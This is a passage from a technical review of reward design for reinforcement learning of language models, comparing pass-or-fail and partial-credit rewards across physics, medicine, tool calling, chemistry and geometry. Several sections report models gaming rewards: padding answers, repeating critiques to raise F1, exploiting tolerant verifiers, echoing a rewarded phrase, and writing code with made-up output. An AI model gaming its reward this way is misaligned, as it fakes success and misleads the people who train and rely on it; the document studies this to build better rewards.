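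These bonuses reward the form of an answer, not its similarity to a reference. The total can't exceed 1, so a correct answer gains nothing from them, but a wrong answer can earn up to 0.45.

The table compares the two models after 60 training steps from the same random seed. PhyX is multiple choice, and a language model judged the answers to the other four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Pass-or-fail | With bonuses |
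| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench (open-ended) | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| PhyX (1,000 questions) | 73.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |

The author repeated the pass-or-fail run with two more seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on OlympiadBench-Physics and 1.7 on PhysOlym-A, so the gaps of 4.9 and 6.4 points on those benchmarks are probably real. The largest gap, 8.9 points on PhysReason, is less certain because the standard deviation there was 6.4. The version with bonuses had only one run.

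*Physics-R1* explains the result through the gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers. Its training algorithm normalizes rewards within each group, as GRPO does. If a fraction p of the rollouts in a group is correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((1 − p) / p) under a pass-or-fail reward.

Bonuses make the rewards of wrong answers differ from each other. This increases the standard deviation and so shrinks the advantage of a correct answer to roughly

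(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p) + Δ² / 12)

where Δ is the largest possible total bonus, 0.45. If half of the rollouts are correct, the advantage falls from 1 to 0.97. If only one of 16 is correct, it falls from 3.87 to 3.41, a loss of 12%. The effect is therefore small except on hard problems.

A worked example in *Physics-R1* shows a bigger problem. The correct answer is 19.6 newtons, and four of the eight rollouts get it right.

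| Final answer | Pass-or-fail advantage | Reward with bonuses | Advantage with bonuses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19.6 (four rollouts) | +1 | 1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction only | −1 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units only | −1 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| No answer | −1 | 0.00 | −1.59 |

(The paper gives the correct answers an advantage of +1.04, but the rewards in the example work out to +0.96. The corrected figure fits the argument better, since the advantage is supposed to shrink.)

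The bonuses narrow the average gap between correct and wrong answers only slightly, from 2 to 1.91. But they cut the penalty for a badly wrong, nicely formatted answer by more than half, so it is penalized less than an answer that is off by only 1%. In the training groups, the bonuses changed the order of 14.3% of pairs of rollouts. Of these changes, 87% were among wrong answers, where reordering does nothing to favour correct physics.

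Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages a variance of exactly 1 under any reward, unless all the rollouts tie. *Physics-R1* also cites this variance, the maximum possible, as a benefit of pass-or-fail rewards, but it isn't specific to them. Rewards differ in how much of the variance separates correct answers from wrong ones. Under pass-or-fail it is all of the variance, and with the bonuses in this example it is 91%.

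Partial credit also had little chance to help in this experiment. Before training, the author removed problems that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total, and then sampled 16 rollouts for each remaining problem. Both choices made groups without any correct answer much less common, and those are the groups where partial credit can add the most.

The argument also assumes that a rejected answer is wrong. This is reasonable for physics problems with one answer and a verifier that recognizes equivalent formulas, but much less so for function calls with a single reference. If some rejected rollouts are valid alternatives, a wide gap between accepted and rejected answers only pushes the model away from those alternatives more strongly.

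### Partial credit from a rubric

Medical advice rarely has a single correct wording, so Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question (*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, 2026). For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be that the answer mentions calling emergency services. A second language model decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward combined those decisions.

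Ahmadi and colleagues avoided a pass-or-fail reward because it could give every answer in a group the same reward, and do so in many groups. Long rubrics make this likely. Suppose a rubric has 18 criteria and an answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. Only 1.8% of answers would meet all 18. With six answers per question, as in this study, about 90% of groups would contain no passing answer, even though answers would meet more than 14 criteria on average.

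However, all four rewards the study compares are graded, so it doesn't test what partial credit adds. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with each reward and tested it on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.2% |
| Weighted share of criteria met | 39.6% |
| One overall score from the judge | 41.2% |
| Partial credit plus a bonus for a perfect answer | 49.8% |
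| Partial credit scaled by the number of criteria | 50.2% |

The researchers designed the last two themselves, and these did significantly better than the other two. The improvement over the untrained model also includes the effect of the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning.

Graded rewards vary a lot in quality, but Ahmadi and colleagues' explanation for the best result is flawed. They say that increasing the reward for questions with more criteria makes the model learn more from difficult questions. But this multiplies every reward for a given question by the same factor, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The third reward in the table has no such scaling, and its accuracy was almost identical. The gains more likely come from something the two new rewards share, such as the way they penalize harmful content.

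Rubrics also show that fairness to alternative answers is separate from partial credit. A rubric can accept any wording that meets its criteria, so it can be fair even if it rewards only a perfect score. The model would rarely receive such a reward, however, so partial credit is used in this task to make rewards more frequent.

### How to test fairness separately

Comparing an exact-match reward with a graded one can't show how much it matters to treat valid alternative solutions fairly, because the graded reward also changes how often the model gets a training signal. Accuracy is also the wrong measure, because it doesn't show whether the trained model still produces those alternatives.

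A better experiment would compare two verifiers that initially reward correct rollouts equally often. Suppose each prompt has four known correct answers that the model gives equally often before training. One verifier accepts only the recorded answer, and the other accepts each correct rollout at random with a probability of 25%. Both would at first reject about three quarters of the correct rollouts and leave about the same number of groups without a reward, but only the exact-match verifier would keep rejecting the same three answers. Counting how many of the four answers each model still gives after training would show the effect of this difference. A third run with a similarity reward would show whether partial credit preserves the alternatives.

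Egashira and colleagues similarly compared random and systematic rejection in arithmetic experiments, but each problem had only one correct answer. Xu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of fairness with TinyV, because they made a checker accept more correct answers without adding partial credit. However, this change also made the reward signal more frequent, since it left fewer questions without an accepted rollout.

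A small version of the test would be enough for function calling. Researchers could train one model with Sim-RL and another with a pass-or-fail reward, then give both a set of requests like the WordPress one and count how often each leaves out the optional argument. The earlier advantage calculations suggest that both models would leave it out less and less often as training continues.

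## How partial credit distorts training

Partial credit lets a model learn when none of its rollouts is fully correct, but the model can also earn that credit without solving the task. Researchers call such extra reward "reward shaping", and they worked out when it is safe long before they used it to train language models.

### The shaping theorem

The standard result comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), by Ng, Harada and Russell. In one of their examples, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

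Their solution gives each state of the task a number called its potential, Φ, which might measure how close the cyclist is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, riding away from the goal costs exactly as much as riding back earns, so a full circle earns nothing.

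Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to the reward never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that for any other form of extra reward, there is some task in which the policies that earn the most are no longer the best ones.

The guarantee holds because the extra rewards cancel when added up over an episode of T steps:

Σ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

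Each potential between the first and last is added to the sum when the cyclist arrives at the state and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel. The potential at the end of the episode has to be 0, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began.

A language model's episode begins with the prompt, and each new token leads to a new state. Under the theorem, all rollouts for a prompt must receive the same total extra reward. A similarity bonus on the finished answer violates this condition. Sim-RL gives 1 for the full WordPress call and 0.5 for the short one, and no choice of Φ can produce different totals from the same prompt. Setting the potential of each finished answer equal to its similarity score would not work, because the episode would then need one more step, from the finished answer to an end state with potential 0, and that step would cancel the bonus.

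The theorem doesn't help the version of GRPO that scores only finished outputs. Shaping in the form the theorem allows adds the same reward to every rollout in a group, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Any similarity bonus that affects this kind of training is therefore outside the theorem's guarantee. Shaping in the allowed form can help only algorithms that credit individual steps.

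A bonus outside the guarantee can still be harmless. If the answer with the highest reward is correct and the model can produce it reliably, the model still does best by producing it. The bonus can do harm when a wrong answer outscores a right one, as a near-copy of a reference patch can, or when the model can't reliably produce the best answer.

### When a near miss pays better than trying

Suppose a model can approach a task in two ways. The safe approach always produces a slightly wrong answer, which earns a reward of 0.5. The ambitious approach earns 1 when it solves the task, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is only 0.4, so training favours the safe approach even though a correct answer earns the highest reward.

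The table shows a group of ten rollouts, five of each kind.

| Rollouts | Graded reward | Advantage | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe near miss (five) | 0.5 | +0.14 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ambitious, succeeds (two) | 1 | +1.57 | 1 | +2 |
| Ambitious, fails (three) | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the graded reward, the ambitious rollouts have an average advantage of −0.14, so training discourages the features they share, such as the opening lines that commit the model to the harder approach. With the pass-or-fail reward, their average advantage is +0.5.

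The two successes still get the largest advantages in the group, so the model also learns from them. If its success rate with the ambitious approach rises above 50% before it abandons that approach, the preference reverses. But if success depends on luck or on a skill that improves slowly, the model settles on the near miss and rarely gets the practice it needs to improve.

If a success earns 1 and a failed attempt earns 0, a certain near miss worth c has a higher expected reward than an attempt that succeeds with probability p whenever c is greater than p. The risk that training favors near misses is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where p is low and partial credit is also most useful.

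Lowering c reduces the risk. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on customer-service tasks in which the tools sometimes fail. A completed task earns up to 1, and an uncompleted one earns at most 0.3 times the share of the required actions that the model took. With this cap, a near miss earns more on average than an honest attempt only if the attempt has less than a 30% chance of success. Dropping partial credit altogether was unattractive because every rollout would then have earned the same reward on 38% of the training tasks.

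Even with the cap, a success does not always earn more than a failure. The reward for a completed task shrinks as the episode gets longer, and at 47 steps it reaches 0.3, which is no more than a failure earns if it included every required action. Repeating the same call also lowers the reward, so a slow and repetitive success can earn less than such a failure.

Chen and colleagues avoided another version of the near-miss problem. Some of their training tasks are impossible because every useful tool is blocked, and the right response is to stop and hand the case to a human. They did not reward stopping, because the model might have learned to give up on tasks it could solve. As a result, the reward does not train the model to recognize when stopping is correct.

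With failing tools, their 4-billion-parameter model completed 26.4% of 402 held-out tasks, up from 20.1% before training. They trained each model only once and didn't compare different caps, so the result can't show how much the cap contributed.

### Training on answers that are nearly right

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when near misses earn full credit. In the same arithmetic task they used to study wrongful rejection, they made the verifier accept any wrong answer within a set distance of the correct one. One version allowed an error of up to 10%, and another allowed up to 100%, which covers everything between zero and twice the correct answer.

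By about step 50 of 500, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, so the models had little to learn from and their true accuracy stalled. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts errors of up to 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
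| Accepts errors of up to 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |

Both models still improved a lot on their starting accuracy of 16% to 21%, because learning to get close involves much of the same arithmetic as learning to be exact. But the share of questions OLMo solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 75.8% before training to 70.4% after training with the 10% tolerance.

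Accepting answers at random, even at a rate of 50%, did much less harm than accepting any answer within 10% of the correct one, because a model can learn to exploit only the 10% margin.

The experiment distorts rewards more than most partial credit does. A reward of 0.9 for a near miss and 1 for an exact answer would still train the model towards exact answers, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. The result applies more directly to similarity scores that give some wrong answers full marks, as ROUGE-L may when a call contains C instead of C++.

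A stricter tolerance can make training worse. Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted range in half, so that the verifier accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the models finished with lower accuracy, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. A model that can't calculate exactly does best to aim for the middle of the accepted range, and halving the range moved the middle from the correct answer to a point slightly above or below it.

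The starting model mattered too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, got worse during training at every tolerance except the smallest, one part in 10,000, where its accuracy stalled. The researchers think this is probably because the model could already give nearly correct answers, so rewarding them encouraged no further improvement. The three-stage mathematics checker that Xin tested also uses a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

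Partial credit often rewards a feature that tends to accompany good work, such as a certain format. To study this, Egashira and colleagues gave full reward to any output containing a chosen three-word phrase. For each phrase, they had first measured whether outputs containing it were correct more or less often than other outputs for the same question. They express this difference as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give the outputs containing the phrase.

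| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Average true advantage | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat the prompt, which contains that phrase, instead of answering. Rewarding "Let me verify" did little damage, because the phrase was rarer and the model stopped using it. When the rewarded phrase was the one that tended to appear in correct work, accuracy still stayed well below what a perfect verifier achieved. Designers can rule out the worst choices of what to credit by checking before training whether a phrase tends to appear in correct work, but rewarding a phrase that passes this check can still hurt accuracy.

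### Padding and repetition

Models have exploited similarity scores since researchers first used them as rewards. From about 2016, researchers trained translation, captioning and summarization systems to maximize their word overlap with a reference. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that some systems learned to write text that was full of relevant words but not fluent. Researchers responded by mixing in ordinary training on human text or adding hand-written rewards for other qualities. Scores that compared meaning instead of words later reduced the problem considerably.

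A model can still pad its answer when the reward compares meaning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, critique each and choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice was unreliable, because a model can guess correctly. Even in strong models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore also rewarded critiques that resembled those written by humans, as judged by another language model.

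A score can judge a model's current outputs accurately and still fail once the model trains against it. The researchers first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. On 49 examples they had labelled by hand, a version of recall had been the most accurate method they tried, identifying good and bad critiques correctly 94% of the time. But when the model trained on recall, it learned to write a huge number of critiques, and its benchmark scores fell while its training reward rose.

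The researchers then switched to F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the model's points that match the human's. Irrelevant critiques lower precision, so padding should no longer raise the reward. But late in longer training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its choices got worse while its similarity reward rose.

Repetition can raise F1 if the judge counts every copy as a match. Suppose the human makes two points and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point six times, six of its nine points match. Precision rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. The reward required an F1 above 0.5, so the copies would turn a failing critique into a passing one.

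Wang and colleagues now tell the judge to check for repeated arguments before scoring, but they don't report how well this works. The judge must still decide whether a reworded critique is a repetition.

In emotion recognition, a model watches a video and names the person's emotions in its own words. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored these answers with a measure that treats synonyms as one emotion. Adding synonyms therefore didn't lower the score, and each additional word might match something in the reference, so the model learned to write long lists.

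The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the number of words in the model's answer (n) exceeds the number in the reference (m). The table shows each penalty's factor when the model lists six emotions and the reference has three, and the test score after training with that penalty.

| Factor | Six words instead of three | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
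| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| m / n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| log m / log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate. The penalties seem to lower the test score by up to 0.8 points, but the test uses the same kind of score that the model had learned to exploit, so padding may have inflated the score of the model trained without a penalty.

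The logarithmic factor is the mildest in this example but the harshest when the reference has only one word. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so adding a second word reduces the reward to zero. All three penalties also treat the reference as complete. If a person in the video is both nervous and amused and the annotator wrote only "nervous", a model that names both loses reward even though its answer is better.

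Function calling has the same problem when a reward counts how many of the reference calls a model has made. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, address it with a budget. The model may make half as many calls again as the reference, rounded up, before it loses anything. Above that budget B, a model that makes n calls gets a penalty of

−0.5 × (n − B) / B

If the reference has four calls, the call budget B is 6, and a model that makes 12 calls gets a penalty of −0.5. The penalty has a weight of 0.15, so it lowers the total reward by 0.075. Covering one more of the four reference steps adds 0.125. If the other parts of the reward stay the same, six calls over budget raise the expected reward when they have a better than 60% chance of covering another step.

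The researchers tested the penalty by training Qwen3-4B with it, without it, and with a stricter version that allows no extra calls. All three benchmarks measure tool use.

| Penalty | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With extra calls allowed | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No extra calls allowed | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

The strict version did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks. A model may need to look something up before it can act, and a strict budget discourages these useful calls along with the wasteful ones.

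The differences may be partly noise. When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated their training data with another language model, the same Qwen model's BFCL score fell from 29.0 to 22.6. They describe this 6.4-point drop as within noise, and it is about as large as the biggest effect in the table.

### Credit for the right part of a wrong answer

A reward that adds up points for separate parts of an answer can give credit for parts that are useless on their own. Suppose the correct function is `check_wordpress`, and a second function, `check_drupal`, takes the same address and user agent but looks for different software. A model that calls `check_drupal` with the right arguments has checked for the wrong software, but a reward that scores arguments separately may still give it most of the points.

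*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for arguments unless the function name is correct. A correct name earns 0.4. If the argument names also match the reference exactly, the call earns another 0.3, and if all the values match as well, it earns the last 0.3. The call to `check_drupal` earns nothing because its function name doesn't match the reference.

They compared this gated reward with a pass-or-fail reward and with the additive reward from *ToolRL*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,000 training examples. They ran each comparison twice, once with all the examples and once with a curriculum that kept choosing examples suited to the model's current ability.

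| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCLv3, all examples | BFCLv3, curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-or-fail | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Additive | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The gated reward gave the best results in all four columns, beating the additive reward by 1.9 to 6.9 points. The gate may not explain the whole gain, because the two rewards also differ in other ways. For example, the additive reward gives credit for each correct value, while the gated one requires every value to be right.

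Both graded rewards also beat pass-or-fail, whereas *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* found that pass-or-fail did better with the same starting model. The model's initial strength therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results in function calling. A more likely explanation is that the studies gave partial credit for different things, although the amount of training data also differed.

The gate doesn't make the reward fairer to valid alternatives. The short WordPress call has the right name but lacks an argument, so it earns 0.4, while a call that includes both arguments but names the wrong website earns 0.7.

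*MATCH* also doesn't penalize surplus calls. The program pairs each reference call with the best unused call to the same function and ignores the rest, so a model could write five versions of a call and be scored on only the best one. There is no sign in the published results that this happened on a large scale. On questions where no function was suitable, the model trained with the gated reward and the curriculum correctly made no call 80% of the time, slightly more often than the one trained with the additive reward and the curriculum. Counting the calls per request would be a more direct check.

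Wang and colleagues use a stronger gate, which rewards similar critiques only if the model also chose the better response. This prevents the worst case, in which a wrong choice outscores a right one. The gate raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 62.8% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8% for the gated version, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) It also removes the main benefit of partial credit. If every rollout in a group makes the wrong choice, they all get 0 unless one has a format error, and the model learns nothing about which critique was better.

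### Paying for each step only once

In longer tasks, a model can collect partial credit by repeating the same useful step. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose SCPO, which rewards each step of a reference only once. They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that a model carries out through text commands, and on WebShop, a simulated online store.

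When some of the model's rollouts in a group succeed and others fail, SCPO uses the longest successful one as the reference and looks for similar steps in the failed ones. A language model trained to compare texts scores how similar each pair of steps is. A failed rollout earns credit for a match only if the matching reference step comes after every step already credited, so opening the same fridge five times earns credit only once.

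The partial credit affects only the comparison between individual steps. It doesn't change the score for the whole rollout, so a failed rollout is still scored as a failure.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SCPO succeeded on 93.7% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with a published 86.7% for the method it builds on. When the researchers allowed repeated credit, success fell to 90.1%. The 93.7% and 90.1% figures are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 1.6 points, so their ranges overlap. The rule against repeated credit seems to matter most in two of the six task types. Without it, success fell from 88.6% to 66.5% in "Look" tasks and from 90.9% to 77.8% in tasks that involve handling two objects. In the simplest tasks, the version with repeated credit did slightly better.

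Using a successful rollout as the reference is less unfair than using a recorded answer, because any solution the verifier accepts can be the reference. But each group still has only one reference, so a failed rollout that was following a different workable plan may match few of the reference's steps and receive little credit.

SCPO also needs at least one success in the group, so it can't help when every rollout fails. Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar effect, either. The researchers saw no clear improvement in early tests on mathematics and code, which they attribute to a scoring model that couldn't tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one. They acknowledge that giving credit only once limits the damage from bad matches but doesn't guarantee a better policy. The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee one either, because the total credit depends on how far each failed rollout got.

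### Checking for real success

None of these safeguards covers every exploit, so researchers also need to measure whether the model is solving more tasks. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the recall version would have seemed to be working judging by the training reward alone, and the problem was visible only in the falling benchmark scores.

Egashira and colleagues went further and replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals during training. In runs that had stalled at a lower accuracy, using the perfect verifier for one step in ten was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, though training took longer. Other runs had collapsed because the faulty verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the models had learned to write code with made-up output. Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten only slowed that collapse, and preventing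 it required using it for one step in two.

Even in the runs that recovered, the faulty verifier usually ended up accepting every wrong answer. It then gave all rollouts the same reward, so the model learned only from the occasional steps with accurate rewards. Nine tenths of the later training steps could therefore be wasted, even though the final accuracy looks good.

A sum is easy to check accurately, but comparing answers with the reference isn't an accurate check for a task with many solutions. Relying on that comparison to decide which answers are correct would bring back the wrongful rejections that partial credit was meant to soften. It would also distort held-out tests, because a model that began to solve more tasks in ways the reference doesn't include would appear to be getting worse.

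## Scoring whether an answer works

A reward must recognize valid alternatives to give them full marks. If there are only a few correct answers, people can list them. If there are many, a program may be able to check what an answer achieves or how close it comes to the goal. When no program can run the answer, designers usually have a language model judge its meaning.

### Listing the accepted answers

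Wu and colleagues train models to operate a computer from screenshots, and their reward uses a list of accepted actions for each screen. An action has a type, such as a click or a key press, and it may also have a position on the screen or a value, such as the key to press. The program compares the model's action with one accepted action at a time:

score = (10t + 5p + 4v) / (sum of the weights that apply)

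- t is 1 if the action types match and 0 otherwise.
- p is 1 near the centre of the target and between 0.5 and 1 elsewhere inside it. Outside the target, it falls from 0.5 towards 0 with distance.
- v is 1 for an exact match of the value, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise.

A click has no value, so its weights add up to 15, and a key press has no position, so its weights add up to 14. The action's reward is its highest score against any item on the list.

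If the user has already selected a file, the list might contain both double-clicking it and pressing Enter. A model that presses Enter scores 0 against the double-click but 14/14 against the key press, so it gets full marks. The program compares whole actions, so a model can't earn full marks by combining parts of two answers, as "4 9" could in the contest problem when the reward counted single words.

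To build the lists, a 32-billion-parameter model proposed an action for each screen five times, and human annotators discarded the wrong proposals. The annotators covered 11,000 screens in about 120 hours, or roughly 40 seconds per screen.

The list leaves out any action that the large model didn't propose in those five attempts, even if it would have worked. If the list contains only clicks, a working keyboard shortcut scores 0, while a click on the wrong button still earns at least 10/15, or 0.67, for having the right type. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are incomplete and that some correct actions therefore get a lower reward.

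They distilled a 2-billion-parameter model from the larger one, then tested the list on it. OSWorld consists of tasks in real desktop applications, and Lite-Bench is their own set of 160 tasks. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Stage of training | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 6.04% | 32.35% |
| After distillation | 11.56% | 55.88% |
| Then GRPO with one accepted action | 6.56% | 52.94% |
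| Then GRPO with the list | 11.84% | 60.58% |

With one accepted action per screen, GRPO erased nearly all of the OSWorld gain from distillation. Using the list of accepted actions prevented that loss but added only 0.3 points, compared with 4.7 on Lite-Bench. This is better evidence about fairness than the earlier comparisons of graded and pass-or-fail rewards, because both GRPO runs used the same graded score and differed only in how many actions they accepted.

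Wu and colleagues also counted how many different valid actions the model used, sampling eight actions on each of 50 screens. They found 33 both before and after GRPO with the list, and conclude that the model did not collapse onto fewer solutions. But it had little variety to lose. After GRPO, 255 of the 400 samples were valid, and at eight per screen these must come from at least 32 screens. With only 33 different valid actions, the model found more than one on at most one screen. They give no count for the run with one accepted action, so the experiment can't show whether the list preserved more variety than that run did.

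### Predicting what a reaction will produce

A list is impractical for chemical synthesis, where many sets of starting materials may work and a chemist can't confirm one at a glance. Lan and colleagues instead use a forward model, which predicts the product of a reaction from its starting materials. Their reward for a valid proposal is

R = αc + βf − cf − 1

where c is 1 if the proposal matches the recorded reaction, and f is 1 if the forward model predicts the target molecule. The weights α and β set the value of each kind of success. A proposal that doesn't describe valid molecules gets −1.

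The table shows the rewards under three sets of weights and the results on 5,007 test reactions from patents. Exact match is the share of the model's first answers that reproduce the record. Round-trip accuracy is the share for which the forward model predicts the target.

| α and β | Both match | Record only | Forward model only | Neither | Exact match | Round-trip accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
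| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| 1.8 and 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

The setting in the second row does better than the one in the last row at both satisfying the forward model and reproducing the record, so improving on one measure doesn't always mean doing worse on the other. The last two rows alone look like a trade-off because each setting is better on a different measure.

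Round-trip accuracy also doesn't rise consistently with the credit given to valid alternatives. The setting with the highest round-trip accuracy gives a workable but unrecorded proposal a reward of 0, halfway between its lowest and highest rewards. The setting with the lowest accuracy of the three places such a proposal two thirds of the way up its reward range. Lan and colleagues don't explain this, and they report only one result per setting, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

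The forward model can wrongly reject a workable reaction that isn't in the record, and the proposal then gets −1, the same score as gibberish. It can also accept a reaction that would fail in the laboratory, and the policy then learns to propose similar ones. Round-trip accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem, because the same forward model supplies both the training reward and the test score.

Lan and colleagues therefore asked chemists to rank the proposals for 131 test molecules by feasibility, without knowing where each came from. The chemists ranked the model's proposal above the recorded reaction in 71.8% of cases and below it in 27.5%. In one case, the recorded reaction uses a tin compound, while the model proposed a tin-free route whose product might be easier to purify.

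The ranked cases probably don't represent the whole test set, although the paper describes them as randomly selected. The model's first answer matches the record for 57.9% of the test set, and identical proposals should tie, yet the chemists recorded only one tie. The selection most likely left out cases where the model's answer matched the record. If so, the 71.8% is how often the chemists preferred the model's answer when it differed from the record.

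*RETRODFM-R* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a model trained with an exact-match reward. Chemists compared 100 of the model's proposals with the recorded reactions. All 100 differed from the record, so exact match would have scored them as wrong. In 66% of the responses, the chemists judged the model's proposal to be as good as the record or better. Many of the differences were small, such as bromine in place of chlorine.

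Nobody ran the reactions to test these judgments. The forward model also doesn't account for the price and availability of the starting materials, the reaction conditions or the yield, so a proposal can pass the check and still be useless to a chemist.

### Counting constraints in geometry

Some tasks come with a precise definition of success. In *Internalizing Geometric Law*, Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to turn a written description of a figure into exact coordinates. Every description has infinitely many correct answers, because moving or rotating a correct figure gives another. Requiring the coordinates to match a reference answer would rule out nearly all of them.

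Their program instead measures how far the figure is from meeting each constraint, such as two lines being parallel or a circle touching a side. The reward is

R = (6 / C) Σ exp(−rᵢ / 0.1) + 4S − min(4, D)

where C is the number of constraints and rᵢ is the error on constraint i. S is 1 if the figure meets all the constraints almost exactly and 0 otherwise. D counts degenerate parts, such as several points in the same place. Without the penalty for these, a model could satisfy many constraints by collapsing the figure.

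A figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints and badly misses the other two scores 5.25, while a correct one scores 10. Without the success bonus, the correct figure would score only 6, so the model would gain little from fixing the last two errors.

The researchers trained separate models with different rewards. They tested each on 300 generated problems at three levels of difficulty and on 86 problems adapted from a school geometry benchmark.

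| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | School problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 55% | 37% | 18% | 57% |
| Pass-or-fail | 63% | 51% | 35% | 59% |
| Partial credit only | 46% | 41% | 9% | 62% |
| Partial credit, bonus and penalty | 62% | 50% | 41% | 66% |
| Total error, bonus and penalty | 59% | 47% | 18% | 60% |

On hard problems, partial credit alone left the model worse than before training. Adding the bonus and the penalty together raised the score to 41%, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

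The full reward led to six more correct solutions than pass-or-fail on the 100 hard problems, but only four more across all 300 generated problems (153 versus 149). Any advantage from partial credit is therefore small and limited to the harder or less familiar problems.

The last row shows that how a reward combines errors can matter more than whether it gives partial credit. The reward in that row replaces the separate scores with a single score based on the sum of the squared errors. If a figure satisfies 15 constraints perfectly and misses one by 10 units, its score is exp(−100/10), or about 0.00005, so it gets almost no credit for the 15 it satisfies. Among 3,893 partly correct figures, 60% scored close to zero this way.

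### Rewarding better solutions to graph problems

In some problems, a valid answer can be better or worse than another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NPG-Muse*, trained models on three kinds of graph problems, including finding the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. An optimal route earns 2, and a route that breaks the rules, for instance by skipping a city, earns −1. Any other valid route earns

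0.5 × (shortest possible length / length of the model's route)²

If the shortest route is 1,000 kilometres, a route of 1,250 kilometres gets a reward of 0.32 and one of 1,010 kilometres gets 0.49. Two equally short routes get the same reward, even if they visit the cities in a different order, because the check compares only their lengths.

The large gap between 0.49 and 2 limits the appeal of near misses, much like the caps on partial credit described earlier. The −1 for an invalid route has the opposite effect. If a model can choose between a safe route that scores 0.49 and a method that produces either an optimal route or an invalid one, the riskier method earns a higher average reward only if it succeeds at least about half the time.

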